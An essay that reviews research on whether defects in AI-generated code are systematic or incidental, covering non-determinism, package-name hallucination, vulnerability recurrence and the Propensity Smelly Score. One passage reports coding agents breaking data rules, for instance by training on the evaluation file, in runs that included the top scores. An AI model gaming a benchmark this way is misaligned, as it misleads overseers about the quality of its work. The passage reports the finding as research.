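# Whether developers can tell systematic from incidental defects in AI-generated code, and what a model-confidence score changes

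## What makes a defect systematic, and what would it mean to recognise one?

Programmers increasingly have large language models write code, which they then review as they would a colleague's work. When a colleague makes a mistake, the reviewer can ask how it happened and may already know the colleague's bad habits. The reviewer has no such background for a model's mistake, which may recur in program after program or hardly ever happen again.

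A model-introduced defect is any flaw that entered the code through a language model's output. It is systematic if the model produces it repeatedly across samples, prompts or similar tasks, and incidental if it appears in one output and rarely recurs under similar conditions. Attribution is the reviewer's judgement about which kind a defect is. This matters because correcting one instance of a systematic defect leaves its source in place, whereas correcting an incidental defect mostly resolves the problem. Researchers have proposed helping reviewers with a confidence signal, a number or label derived from the model's internal probabilities, such as the Propensity Smelly Score (PSC). Whether any signal can help depends on what "systematic" means in practice and how a reviewer could recognise a systematic defect from the code in front of them.

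### A smell and a bug

The Python function below averages the delays of a list of flights. It gives the right answer for any non-empty list, but it has two defects.

```python
def mean_delay(flights):
    count = len(flights)
    total = 0
    for flight in flights:
        total += flight["delay"]
    return total / len(flights)
```

The second line stores the length of the list in `count`, which is never used afterwards. This does no harm when the program runs, but it is a code smell, a pattern that makes code harder to read or maintain without necessarily making it fail. The next programmer has to work out whether `count` had a purpose. The last line contains a bug, because if the list is empty, its length is zero, the division fails and the program stops with an error.

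Pylint, a tool that checks Python code against fixed rules, detects the smell but not the bug. It reports the unused variable as W0612 and the function's missing description as C0116. The letter W stands for a warning, C for a breach of convention and R for code that needs restructuring.

Pylint's reports of code smells are not always correct. Velasco, Rodriguez-Cardenas and colleagues (2024) checked samples of these reports by hand in *How Propense Are Large Language Models at Producing Code Smells?* and found that five kinds had a precision near zero, mostly because Pylint could not locate the smell correctly. A faulty rule will produce the same error whenever the same code pattern comes up, so a reviewer who only counts warnings can mistake a repeated error in the checker for a systematic defect in the model's code.

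### How one prompt yields different programs

A language model writes code one token at a time, a token being a unit of text that is often only part of a word. At each step the model computes a raw score for every token in its vocabulary, which for one of the models in that 2024 benchmark held 32,016 tokens. A formula called softmax turns the scores into probabilities:

$$P(t)=\frac{e^{z_t/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

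Here *z*<sub>t</sub> is the score of token *t*, and *T* is the temperature, a setting that controls how random the choice of token is. The software draws one token at random according to these probabilities, adds it to the text, and runs the model again on the longer text.

In an invented example, a model has just written the first line of `mean_delay`, and at temperature 1 the next token is `total` with probability 60%, `count` with 30% and `return` with 10%. About three programs in ten will then begin by storing a count. Whether later code uses that count depends on the tokens sampled next, so the W0612 smell appears in only some of those programs. Lowering the temperature to 0.5 squares the probabilities and rescales them to about 78%, 20% and 2%, so the unused count becomes rarer but still occurs.

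*An Empirical Study of the Non-determinism of ChatGPT in Code Generation* (Ouyang, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) was the first systematic study of this effect in code. It defined non-determinism as inconsistency between the programs produced when the same prompt is submitted in separate requests. Outputs can vary even at a temperature of zero, which should prevent this because the software always takes the most likely token. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a 2025 article from the AI company Thinking Machines, reports that 1,000 identical requests at temperature zero for a text about the physicist Richard Feynman produced 80 different texts. All 1,000 responses were identical for the first 102 tokens, after which 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight gave it as "New York City".

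The cause is that the servers process many users' requests in batches. Batch size changes the order in which the hardware adds numbers, and because computers round at each addition, the order changes the last digits of the result. When two tokens are nearly tied, that is enough to change which one ranks higher. When the company rewrote the calculations so that batch size no longer affected the result, all 1,000 texts came out identical.

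One swapped token can change a whole program, since every later token depends on it. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) compared two runs of the same model at temperature zero. Both runs had the same request, to make a class in the Django web framework work with Python's standard iteration. Their output matched for 93 tokens. At the 94th, the model wrote that it would "search for" the class in one run and "check" the source code in the other. In the first run, it looked in a single file, inserted the new method in the wrong place and broke the program's syntax. In the second, it searched a whole directory, found the right place and solved the task. The misplaced method looks like an incidental defect because it appeared in only one run, but two runs are far too few to tell.

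A model that picks each token partly by chance can still have strong habits. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Token Signatures of Code*, had ten models each write 1,000 programs for each of 22 machine-learning tasks, then repeat the whole set. They trained a simple classifier to tell two collections of programs apart by how often each word occurs. It did no better than chance on two collections from the same model, but easily separated collections from different models. One word, `exist_ok`, was almost enough to separate GPT-4o from GPT-5.2. It is an option that stops Python from raising an error when a folder already exists, and in one run only 20 of GPT-4o's 22,000 programs contained it. Leaving it out is a habit but need not be a defect, since a program can check for the folder in another way. The result shows that a model's habit is a stable frequency across many programs, which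 no single program can reveal.

### Authorship, recurrence and intent

A reviewer who says "the AI did this" may mean that the AI wrote the defective code, that it makes this kind of mistake repeatedly, or that it introduced the defect intentionally. Evidence for one of these claims is often not evidence for the others.

The version history can show who wrote a piece of code, as can a provenance label, which marks code that a model wrote. A model certainly wrote the misplaced Django method, but knowing this doesn't help predict whether the model will misplace it again.

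Intent is much harder to establish, and recurrence does not settle it either. In *Identical Runs, Different Results*, Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka (2026) tested coding agents, which are programs that let a model run tools and edit files by itself. They ran six combinations of agent and model 52 times each on one task, improving a program that predicts flight delays. In 10 of the 312 runs, the delivered code broke the task's rules about data, for instance by training on the file meant for evaluation, and those ten runs included the seven highest scores. They describe what the code did and "make no claim about intent". The low rate could not show whether this was cheating, since a person may cheat deliberately only once or misspell a word for years out of habit.

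Survey questions can conflate systematic defects with intentional ones. In *A Causal Perspective on Measuring, Explaining and Mitigating Smells in LLM-Generated Code*, Velasco, Rodriguez-Cardenas and colleagues (2026) asked developers how likely a smell was to have arisen "systematically or intentionally" rather than accidentally. A high rating can mean that the developer expects the model to repeat the smell or thinks the model meant to produce it.

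### Recurrence across samples, wordings and tasks

Whether a defect recurs depends on what stays fixed and what varies between attempts. The narrowest test repeats the same prompt to the same model. A wider test rewords the prompt but keeps the request the same, and a still wider one uses other tasks that call for similar code. If a flaw appears on every repetition but disappears when the programmer rewords the request, the wording caused much of it. If it survives rewording but never appears in other tasks, it is specific to that task. A flaw that recurs across tasks is the strongest evidence that the model itself tends to produce it.

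Kordonsky, Levi and colleagues (2026), in *Extracting Recurring Vulnerabilities from Black-Box LLM-Generated Software*, quantified these comparisons for web applications written by six recent models. They treat a vulnerability as a pairing of a feature that users can see with a security rule that the code behind it breaks, such as a login page that allows unlimited attempts. They then look for the same pairing in different programs with the same feature, in programs generated from five wordings of one request, in programs of the same kind (such as online shops), and across programs of different kinds. For one request, a data-visualisation platform, all five wordings asked for the same light salmon background and coral components, so only the language changed.

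Their measures count a pair as recurring once it appears in more than one program of a group. This test is lenient, and it becomes more lenient as the group grows. A flaw that a model produces 5% of the time has about a 2% chance of appearing at least twice among five programs, and about a 45% chance among thirty. A rate is more informative than a yes or no, because *systematic* and *incidental* are two ends of a scale and plenty of behaviour falls between them. When *AgentLens* (2026), a benchmark for coding agents, ran one configuration five times on 32 test points, the agent passed 15 of them every time, failed one every time, and had mixed results on the other 16.

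A defect can also recur without being a systematic fault of the model. At temperature zero, on a server that computes the same way each time, a model will always return the same program for the same prompt, so twenty copies count as one observation. A flaw that depends on a near-tie between two tokens will then look systematic until someone rewords the prompt. The fault may also lie in the request. Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka's task description called one column the scheduled departure time, but the column held the actual departure time, which nobody could know in advance. Any program that follows the description will rely on information that would not be available for a real forecast. More sampling would reproduce the error every time, with any model, until someone corrected the description.

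Whether a defect counts as systematic also depends on how broadly one describes it. In *The Illusion of Safety*, Mahmud, Sikder and colleagues (2026) had three open-weight models, a generation or more behind today's best, solve 851 programming-contest tasks in C++ three times each. They ran the programs under tools that detect memory and arithmetic errors. The share of each model's programs with such an error changed by at most 1.8 percentage points from one round to the next, and they conclude that the models' higher error rate, compared with human programmers, comes from the models rather than from sampling. That seems right for the overall rate, but it leaves open whether the same error recurs on the same task, since the rate would be about as steady if a model scattered its errors at random over 700 or so programs. A model's tendency to make arithmetic errors in C++ may therefore be systematic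 even if each particular error is incidental.

A defect that a model produces repeatedly may also be common in code written by people. Checking this requires comparing the model with people on the same tasks, because repeated sampling shows only what the model does. In Mahmud and colleagues' data, integer overflow affected about 5.1 of every 100 model programs that compiled and 0.7 of every 100 human ones. Reads beyond the end of an array were more common in the human programs, at 1.2 per 100 compared with 0.8 for the model. The contests had already accepted the human programs, which biases the comparison in favour of the humans, so the higher human rate of these reads is more striking than the higher model rate of overflow.

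Many smells appear in both human-written and AI-generated code. In Velasco and colleagues' 2024 benchmark, Pylint reported at least one smell in 79,574 of 232,715 functions from popular open-source projects, about a third. They suspect that models learn smells from such public code, but say that confirming this would need a separate study. An unused variable could therefore be systematic in a model's output and still look exactly like a person's work, so a reviewer looking for code that no human would write would miss it.

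### Counting recurrences

A tester can check directly whether a defect is systematic by prompting the model again and counting how often the defect recurs. The tester settles on a description of the defect before looking at any new programs, generates perhaps 20, and records how many contain it. The count should exclude the original program, because the tester chose it for having the defect.

Suppose that an unused variable appears in 17 of the 20 programs and a failure on empty lists in 1 of the 20. The observed rates are 85% and 5%, but 20 programs pin down the true rates only loosely. A 95% confidence interval gives the range of true rates reasonably compatible with the count. One standard version, the Wilson interval, which Mahmud and colleagues use for their error rates, is

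$$\frac{\hat p+\frac{z^2}{2n}\pm z\sqrt{\frac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n}+\frac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1+\frac{z^2}{n}}$$

where *p̂* is the observed rate, *n* the number of programs and *z* is 1.96.

| Programs with the flaw | Observed rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 17 of 20 | 85% | 64% to 95% |
| 8 of 20 | 40% | 22% to 61% |
| 1 of 20 | 5% | 1% to 24% |

The top and bottom intervals are far apart, so 20 programs are enough to distinguish these two flaws. They are not enough to show that the second flaw is negligible, because its count is also consistent with a true rate of 20%. Even finding no cases in 20 programs would be weak evidence, since a flaw with a true rate of 5% would be absent from all 20 about 36% of the time. Neither label fits a flaw found in 8 of 20 programs, which is more accurately described by its rate.

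These intervals assume that the 20 programs are independent draws under the same conditions. Programs from five wordings of four requests are not quite independent, because those from the same request will resemble one another, so the true uncertainty is wider. The conditions may also change without notice if the model runs behind a web service. Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka fixed the names of their models but could not tell which build the service was running.

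### Why one sighting is weak evidence

A reviewer usually has only one program, with no count of how often a flaw recurs in others. Finding a flaw in that one program is not enough to conclude that it is probably systematic. Systematic flaws keep turning up, but there may be many more kinds of incidental flaw.

If a model has two systematic types of flaw, each present in 80% of its programs, and 100 incidental types, each present in 5%, its average program contains 1.6 systematic flaws (2 × 0.8) and 5 incidental ones (100 × 0.05). About 24% of the flaws that reviewers find are then systematic (1.6 of every 6.6). A reviewer who knew nothing about the types and called every flaw incidental would be right about 76% of the time.

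Repeating the calculation with odds shows how much a second program adds. Before anyone looks at a program, the odds that a given type of flaw is systematic are 2 to 100. A systematic type is 16 times as likely to appear in a program as an incidental one (80% against 5%), so one sighting raises the odds to 32 to 100, which is the same 24% probability as before. If the flaw appears again in a fresh program, the odds rise by another factor of 16, to a probability of 84%. If it doesn't, the probability falls to about 6%.

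The figures are invented, and the answer depends on them. With ten incidental types instead of 100, a flaw seen once would already have a 76% probability of being systematic. But a reviewer cannot tell from the program under review how many incidental types there are. To do better than the base rate, the reviewer needs experience with the same model, a record of its earlier defects, or perhaps a signal from inside the model.

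### Sensitivity and response bias

Recognising systematic defects means giving answers that follow the true recurrence rates. A reviewer who always answers "systematic" will label every systematic defect correctly, but without distinguishing any of them from incidental ones. Signal detection theory separates two things that a count of correct answers combines. Sensitivity is how well a person distinguishes systematic from incidental defects, and response bias is their tendency to favour one answer regardless of which is correct.

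The theory assumes that each flaw leaves the reviewer with an impression, stronger or weaker, that the model will repeat it. Systematic flaws leave stronger impressions on average, but the two groups overlap. The reviewer answers "systematic" whenever the impression passes some threshold. Sensitivity, written d′, is the distance between the averages of the two groups, in standard deviations. Response bias, written *c*, is the position of the threshold relative to the midpoint between them. If *H* is the share of truly systematic flaws that the reviewer calls systematic, and *F* the share of incidental flaws that the reviewer also calls systematic, then

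$$d'=z(H)-z(F),\qquad c=-\tfrac{1}{2}\,[z(H)+z(F)]$$

where *z* here converts a share into a position on the normal curve: 50% becomes 0, 70% becomes 0.52 and 30% becomes −0.52.

Suppose one group of reviewers judges a set of flaws without help, and a similar group judges the same flaws with a confidence score. The first group labels 50% of the systematic flaws as systematic, but also gives that label to 30% of the incidental ones. The table compares two possible effects of showing the score.

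| | "Systematic" answers on systematic flaws | "Systematic" answers on incidental flaws | d′ | *c* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without the score | 50% | 30% | 0.52 | 0.26 |
| With the score, both shares rise | 70% | 50% | 0.52 | −0.26 |
| With the score, only the first share rises | 70% | 30% | 1.05 | 0 |

In the middle row, the score changes many attributions, but only because reviewers lower their threshold for calling a flaw systematic. They separate the two kinds of flaw exactly as well as before, and not very well, with a d′ of 0.52. On a set that is half systematic and half incidental, they are right 60% of the time in both conditions. An experimenter who looked only at the systematic flaws would report a clear improvement, from 50% to 70%. In the bottom row d′ doubles, which means the reviewers have learned something from the score.

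A lower threshold can also make answers less accurate. If only 24% of flaws are systematic, as in the model with 102 types of flaw, the shift in the middle row cuts the share of correct answers from about 65% to 55%, because most of the extra "systematic" answers are given for incidental flaws. A lower threshold might still be worthwhile where missing a systematic flaw does far more harm than a false alarm.

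Recurrence is a matter of degree, so a yes-or-no answer loses some information. An experimenter could instead ask reviewers how many of the model's next 20 programs they expect to contain the flaw, then compare their estimates with the actual counts. With either question, the experimenter needs to know the true rates and so has to sample the model again for every flaw. Without those counts, a rise in "systematic" answers could fit either the middle or the bottom row of the table.

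## How often do models repeat the same defects?

The most direct evidence on how often models repeat a defect concerns references to packages that don't exist, which software can detect without human judgement. Programmers install shared packages by name from public registries, PyPI for Python and npm for JavaScript. Models sometimes invent a plausible package name that neither registry contains. Anyone can register an unused name, so an attacker who learns which names a model tends to invent can publish malware under one and wait for programmers to install it. The attack only works if the model repeats the name, which gave security researchers a reason to measure how often that happens.

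### The same prompt, ten times

Spracklen, Wijewickrama and colleagues (2024), in *We Have a Package for You!*, had 16 models write 576,000 programs in Python and JavaScript. Of the 2.23 million packages the models recommended, 19.7% did not exist. The researchers examined Python more closely using GPT-4 Turbo, GPT-3.5, CodeLlama 7B and DeepSeek 6.7B, which are now several generations old. They randomly selected 500 prompts that had produced an invented package name, ran each one ten more times, and counted how often the same name came back.

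The invented name came back in all ten runs in 43% of cases and in none of them in 39%. It came back more than once in 58% of cases, so about 15% of names returned between two and nine times and 3% returned once. If every invented name had the same chance of returning, the counts would cluster around a single value, but most are either zero or ten. For this defect, then, the division into systematic and incidental is fairly clean. Ten runs give only a rough estimate for any one name, though. A name that returned every time could have a true return rate as low as 72%, and one that never returned could have a rate as high as 28%.

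A model had already invented a name once in response to each of these prompts, so the test matches the situation of a reviewer who has just found an invented name. A reviewer who called every such name systematic would have been right 58% of the time if a name counts as systematic when it returns more than once, and 43% of the time if it has to return every time. Calling every name systematic or every name incidental would therefore often be wrong, and a reviewer who could tell the two kinds apart would do much better.

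Spracklen and colleagues also tested whether invented package names come from sampling unlikely tokens. When they changed the sampling settings to discard the least likely tokens, the rate of invented names rose slightly. Many of these names must therefore have a high probability under the model, so a score that treats low probability as a warning may miss them. Sampling unlikely tokens does matter at extreme settings. At the highest temperature that OpenAI allowed, 31.8% of GPT-3.5's packages were invented, compared with 5.8% in the main test.

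### Invented names in newer models

Churilov (2026), in *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains*, gave the same prompts to five models released between October 2025 and March 2026: Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-5.4-mini, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek V3.2. Between 3.6% and 5.0% of the packages the models mentioned did not exist, about the same as for the best commercial models of 2024.

These results show invented package names recurring across different prompts. The five models named nonexistent packages 6,363 times but used only 2,282 distinct names. All five models invented 104 of those names, which account for 2,699 mentions, or 42%. These shared names averaged 26 mentions each, against 1.7 for the rest. Part of that gap is automatic, since a name invented by all five models must have at least five mentions, but 26 is well above that minimum. Each model answered each prompt only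 once, so the results can't show whether a name would recur if the same prompt were rerun.

Churilov suggests that the models either learned these names from tutorials that refer to a package informally or extended a naming convention too far. Just over half of the 104 names differ from a real package's name by one character. Errors like this are systematic but not specific to any one model.

On average, two models shared only 22% of the names that either one invented. Claude Sonnet and Claude Haiku shared 18%, so one model's invented names are a poor guide to those of another model from the same company.

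Some of the apparent recurrence came from errors in the checker. An earlier version of Churilov's study reported 127 shared names, but 26 of them came from correct code. In Python, a package's import name can differ from the package's own name. Programs import PyYAML as `yaml`, for example. All five models had written such imports correctly, but the checker flagged them anyway. *Evaluating Inference-Time Defenses Against Package Hallucination in LLM-Generated Code* (2026) shows how large this kind of error can be. Its eight models had an invention rate of 24.7%, which would have been 32.3% if the count had included modules that come with the programming language.

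### Vulnerabilities across wordings and applications

Repeated security flaws can't be counted by exact match, as invented names can, because two insecure login pages are rarely identical. Kordonsky and colleagues therefore counted pairs of a feature and a broken security rule. They tested six models from around the end of 2025 and checked 1,050 programs with CodeQL and Semgrep, which search code for insecure patterns. In a sample they inspected by hand, 82% of CodeQL's findings and 74% of Semgrep's were genuine.

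The table shows the share of pairs that recurred across five wordings of the same request, across applications of the same kind, and between one kind of application and all other kinds.

| Model | Five wordings | Same kind | Other kinds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Composer | 36% | 46% | 57% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 30% | 36% | 53% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 25% | 41% | 59% |
| GPT-5.2 | 23% | 34% | 42% |
| Claude 4.5 Opus | 21% | 32% | 54% |
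| Grok | 12% | 28% | 57% |

For every model, most pairs appeared in only one of the five wordings. The scores count each kind of flaw once, however often it occurs, so this result does not show that most of the vulnerabilities a reviewer would see are incidental. Suppose three flaws appear in all five programs and seven others appear in one program each. The score is 30%, but 15 of the 22 instances a reviewer would see are recurring flaws. Spracklen and colleagues started from flaws that had already turned up, so their figures are closer to what a reviewer would see.

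Every model scores higher between kinds of application than within one kind, but the two scores are not comparable. To recur within a kind, a pair has to appear at least twice among about 30 programs. To recur between kinds, a pair found in one kind has to appear just once among the about 120 programs of the other kinds. If every pair occurred at random in 1% of all programs, the within-kind score would be about 14% and the between-kinds score about 70%. Kordonsky and colleagues take the gap as a sign that the flaws come from the model's general coding habits, but it is weak evidence for that. The scores do show that roughly half of the pairs are not confined to one kind of application.

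A prediction test gives better evidence. For each model, the researchers listed which flaws tended to appear with which features, then used the list to predict the flaws in new programs. At least one prediction was correct for 69% of programs with CodeQL and 73% with Semgrep. The same number of random guesses succeeded for only 10% and 20%, a gap that is hard to explain unless the models repeat their flaws.

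The models have many of their recurring flaws in common. When the researchers used another model's list to predict a model's flaws, the share they predicted fell by only about a quarter. Five of the six lists include features with no limit on how often a visitor can make a request. The exception is Gemini 3 Pro, whose most common recurring flaw was leaving on the debug mode of Flask, a Python web framework, which can reveal a program's internals to visitors.

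### Why a high defect rate is not enough

Few studies measure recurrence in any of these ways. According to *Prompt Structure Redistributes, Not Reduces* (2026), researchers mostly assess the security of generated code by counting total weaknesses. For example, *Security of LLM-generated Code* (2026) tested seven older models, including Claude 3 and GPT-4o, on the same 81 Python prompts and found that at least 73% of the resulting programs were vulnerable.

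For one model, 73% is about 59 programs, which could all leave out the same check or each contain a different mistake.

Sorting the flaws by type only partly helps show whether a model repeats the same defect, because one type can cover many different mistakes. A model might write two programs that both allow command injection, which lets an outsider run commands on the computer, but one mishandles a file name and the other fails to check input from a web form.

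Counts that pool several models are also hard to interpret, because the prompts may be responsible for what the models have in common. *Guiding AI to Fix Its Own Flaws* (2025) listed the ten most frequent types of vulnerability for each of eight models. The 80 entries covered only 11 distinct types. The models share their frequent weaknesses, but they all answered the same set of security prompts, which will have elicited some weaknesses more than others.

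*Refusing the Impossible* (2026) tested 17 models for a related fault, making things up in response to flawed requests, such as one for code that uses a fictional package. Differences between prompts explained 34% of the variation in the results. When many models fail on the same prompt, the failure may therefore have more to do with the prompt than with any of the models.

### Defects in human and model code

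*Human-Written vs. AI-Generated Code* (Cotroneo, Improta and Liguori, 2025) compared models with people on a much larger scale. It paired each of 507,044 human-written functions from public projects (285,249 in Python, the rest in Java) with versions by GPT-3.5, DeepSeek-Coder and Qwen2.5-Coder. These are old models, and GPT-3.5's code dates from April 2023. Pylint checked the Python code, PMD, a similar tool, checked the Java code, and Semgrep scanned both for vulnerabilities.

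Pylint found at least one defect in 55% of the human-written Python functions, 39% of GPT-3.5's, 61% of DeepSeek's and 62% of Qwen's. The kinds of defect differed more than the totals. The table shows some of the Python counts as findings per 1,000 functions, and a dash means the paper gives no count.

| Finding | Human | GPT-3.5 | DeepSeek | Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unused argument | – | 116 | 392 | 748 |
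| Access to a protected member | 709 | 25 | – | 371 |
| Command injection | 8 | 47 | 38 | 26 |

The most frequent defect for all three models was an unused argument, an input that a function accepts and then ignores. Nearly half of the findings in human code were for using a part of an object that its author had marked as internal. Programmers often use such parts on purpose. This was also Qwen's second most frequent defect, so it does not distinguish human code from model code in general.

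The models also produced more vulnerabilities than people did, but hardly any new kinds. Semgrep found 25,678 vulnerabilities of 45 kinds in the human Python code and 40,035, also of 45 kinds, in GPT-3.5's. The models therefore repeated the same kinds of flaws across tasks, but each model wrote each function only once, so the counts can't show which flaws would return on a rerun.

The unused arguments may be largely due to how the researchers prompted the models. DeepSeek and Qwen were given a description of the function and its original first line, which lists all its arguments. GPT-3.5's code came from an earlier dataset whose creators had supplied only the description. When a prompt fixes the list of arguments but leaves out the project that needs them, the generated code may not use them all. This could explain why DeepSeek and Qwen left three to six times as many arguments unused as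 GPT-3.5 did. If so, the defect is systematic with prompts that include the first line and might largely disappear with others.

Another comparison fits this explanation. In *Investigating The Smells of LLM-generated Code*, Paul, Zhu and Bayley (2025) gave 1,000 Java tasks to four models from 2021 to 2023 (GPT-3.5, Gemini Pro 1.0, Codex and Falcon-7B). Each task was a plain description with no list of inputs. The researchers checked one solution per task with PMD, Checkstyle and DesigniteJava. The tools were set up to report unused inputs, but the only unused code they found was unused imports.

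### Systematic but not distinctive

Paul and colleagues found that the models' programs had 63% more smells than reference solutions from textbooks and from Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers. The same types of smell were most common in both the human solutions and the models' programs. For smells in the details of the code, such as poor layout or missing comments, the correlation between the human and model counts was about 0.998, where 1 is the maximum.

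Indentation errors alone could explain that correlation, because they outnumber everything else and a single very large value can produce a high correlation. But the ranking doesn't depend on indentation, since all nine types, averaged across the four models, have exactly the same order of frequency as in the human solutions. The correlation for the four types of design smell was lower, at 0.85.

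Magic numbers, which are numbers in code without an explanatory name, appeared 1.3 times per model program and 0.9 times per human solution. A code smell like this can therefore be systematic in model code without distinguishing it from human code.

A defect can also be much more common in models' code than in human code and still be rare. Violations of naming conventions were 11 times as common in the models' programs as in the human ones, but there were only about four per 100 programs. Finding one is some evidence that a model wrote the code, but it gives almost no reason to expect another in the next program.

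### Recurrence within whole projects

All of these comparisons between people and models used short, separate pieces of code. In *Beyond Functional Correctness*, Kashif, Li and colleagues (2026) built ten complete applications, averaging about 17,000 lines each, with Cursor, a code editor whose AI agent can write and change files throughout a project. CodeScene, a tool that looks mainly for large-scale problems such as duplicated code, reported 1,305 issues in the applications, and SonarQube reported 4,805.

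The researchers checked SonarQube's reports by hand and rejected 1,612 of them, about a third, as false alarms. These came from only eight patterns, which averaged about 200 occurrences each. In one case, SonarQube flagged underscores in the class names of a WordPress plugin, although WordPress recommends them. The remaining 3,193 issues were genuine defects and fell into 142 patterns. These were also highly repetitive, averaging 22 occurrences each, but far less so than the false alarms.

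The study can't establish that the 142 patterns are a particular model's habits. Cursor chose the underlying model automatically, so several models may have contributed, and the study had no human-written version of the applications for comparison.

Occurrences of a defect within a project are also not independent. In an app for learning Chinese vocabulary, Cursor wrote separate functions to generate easy, medium and hard quizzes. These functions and their helpers contained about 150 lines of nearly identical code. A single mistake in such code can appear three times even though the model made it only once. An agent that reads existing files before adding to them may also copy its earlier mistakes.

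About 1,900 of the issues SonarQube reported were also specific to technologies such as React, a toolkit for building web pages, and could recur only in projects that used them. A reviewer can therefore better judge whether a defect is systematic by counting the separate projects that contain it than by counting how often it appears in one.

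## What does a model-confidence score measure?

Rerunning a prompt twenty times can show whether a defect recurs, but a reviewer with one program and little time will rarely do it. A score based on the model's probabilities looks like a shortcut, because the model already computes a probability for each token it generates. The Propensity Smelly Score (PSC) combines those probabilities into one number for each code smell.

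### From a Pylint warning to a score

Velasco and colleagues introduced PSC in their 2024 benchmark. Pylint finds a smell and reports the row and column where it begins and ends. The software matches those positions to a span of tokens, from *i* to *j*. The model then processes the code from the beginning and assigns each token in the span a probability given all the text before it. PSC is the average of these probabilities.

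In their 2026 study, Velasco and colleagues use three kinds of average. If *p*<sub>k</sub> is the generation probability of token *k*, the mean version is

$$\text{PSC}_{\text{mean}}=\frac{1}{j-i+1}\sum_{k=i}^{j}p_k$$

The median version takes the middle value of the same probabilities:

$$\text{PSC}_{\text{median}}=\text{median}(p_i,\dots,p_j)$$

The relative version rescales each probability before averaging:

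$$\text{PSC}_{\text{rel}}=\frac{1}{j-i+1}\sum_{k=i}^{j}\frac{p_k-p_{k,\min}}{p_{k,\max}-p_{k,\min}+\epsilon}$$

Here *p*<sub>k,min</sub> and *p*<sub>k,max</sub> are the lowest and highest probabilities at the same token position in a reference sample, and ε is a tiny number that prevents division by zero. A token with a probability of 0.30, at a position where the sample ranges from 0.10 to 0.50, gets a relative value of 0.5. Rescaling makes different smells easier to compare, but the result is no longer a probability. A relative score of 0.9 means the tokens are near the top of their usual range, but that range may be low.

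Both studies treat a score of 0.5 or more as a sign that the model is prone to producing the smell. The 2024 benchmark justifies this threshold by comparing it to a coin flip, since a smell that scores above 0.5 is supposedly more likely to appear than not.

### Five tokens

The coin-flip comparison fails for most spans. Suppose a smell covers five tokens, and the model gives four of them a probability of 0.95 each and the fifth 0.10. The table shows several ways to summarise these five probabilities.

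| Summary | Value |
|---|---|
| Median | 0.95 |
| Mean | 0.78 |
| Geometric mean (fifth root of the product) | 0.61 |
| Lowest probability | 0.10 |
| Product | 0.08 |

Four of the five tokens in this span have a probability of 0.95 and one has a probability of 0.10, so the mean and the median are both far above 0.5. But to write this exact span the model has to choose all five tokens in turn, and the chance of that is 0.95⁴ × 0.10, or about 8%. At a temperature of zero the span would probably never appear, because some other token is likely to be more probable than the one at 0.10. Lin, Liu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Fine-grained Approaches for Confidence Calibration of LLMs in Automated Code Revision* that high values dominate the ordinary mean and low values dominate the geometric mean. PSC therefore tends to hide the one unlikely choice that led to the smell.

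The 8% also doesn't measure how often the smell recurs. It may be too low, because the same smell can take many forms. Instead of `count = len(flights)`, the model may write `n = len(flights)` and never use `n`. It may also be too high, because it applies only when the preceding text is already there. If the model produces that text in only one program in ten, the exact span will appear in less than 1% of its programs.

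Some smells, such as unused variables, also depend on code that comes later. If `mean_delay` had ended with `return total / count`, there would have been no smell, but every token in the line that defines `count` would have had the same probability. PSC therefore can't distinguish a variable that is never used from one that is used later.

Other smells, such as a missing function description, have no tokens of their own. Pylint therefore attaches the missing-description warning to the line that names the function, and PSC averages the probabilities of the tokens there.

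PSC therefore measures how predictable the marked text is at its place in the program. This may be related to how often the model would produce the smell, but that needs testing.

### Scoring code that people wrote

The 2024 benchmark could not test this, because the models did not write the code. Velasco and colleagues took human-written functions from public projects and had two models, CodeLlama and Mistral, compute probabilities for the text. Both models are small by current standards, with 7 billion parameters each. The benchmark covered 13 types of code smell, with 100 examples of each. For both models, 10 of the 13 types had an average score above 0.5.

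The two models' scores were very similar. Both gave their highest score, 0.80, to pairs of type checks that a programmer could merge into one, and their lowest to names containing characters outside the basic English set (0.24 for CodeLlama and 0.20 for Mistral).

These scores measure how strongly a model predicts a smell when a person has written the code leading up to it. A model might continue such code with high probability but almost never begin it on its own. In a mergeable type check such as `isinstance(x, int) or isinstance(x, float)`, the second half largely repeats the first, so given the code up to `or`, a model can easily predict most of the rest. The high score may be due more to this repetition than to any tendency to write redundant checks. The benchmark has no scores for clean code, so it's unclear whether 0.80 is unusually high or typical of code in general.

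Velasco and colleagues acknowledge that their scores come from code that already contained the smells, and that a further study would have to relate those scores to the quality of the code models generate. Paul and colleagues instead had models write programs and counted the smells in them, which requires no assumption about token probabilities.

### Stability under rewriting

The 2026 study tested PSC more thoroughly, on 41 types of smell with 500 examples each. In one test, Velasco and colleagues rewrote the functions in six ways that did not change their behaviour, such as turning `a += 9` into `a = a + 9` or renaming a variable. They then compared the average relative scores of the versions to see whether the score stayed the same.

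The paper reports that 31 of the 41 types (76%) were stable, with a *p*-value of 1 and almost no effect from rewriting. (A *p*-value is the chance of seeing differences at least this large if rewriting had no effect.) The paper's table doesn't quite match, since it shows a *p*-value of 1 for 23 types and no statistically significant difference for 32. Most types were stable on either count.

For nine types, however, the average didn't change, and for most of them the likely reason is where Pylint places its warning. Pylint attaches warnings such as "too many arguments" or "too many branches" to the function's opening line, which comes before the statements that the researchers rewrote, and changing a statement cannot affect the probabilities of earlier tokens. Five of the nine types, all marked on that opening line, also had nearly identical relative scores of 0.03 or 0.04. This suggests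 that PSC was measuring the predictability of the line rather than of the five different smells. The 2024 benchmark had dropped two of those five, too many branches and inconsistent return statements, because Pylint could not locate them correctly.

Scores were least stable for badly formed names, where rewriting explained 18% of the variation. This is unsurprising, since two of the six rewritings change names. Stability shows that small edits rarely change the score much, but a stable score may still fail to predict what a model will write.

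### A comparison with BLEU and CodeBLEU

A second test asked how much PSC reveals about the severity of smells. The measure was information gain,

$$IG(S,X)=H(S)-H(S\mid X)$$

where *H*(*S*) is the uncertainty about whether a piece of code is severely affected, and *H*(*S*|*X*) is the uncertainty that remains once the score *X* is known. PSC had a higher information gain than BLEU and CodeBLEU, two standard measures of how closely generated code resembles a reference solution.

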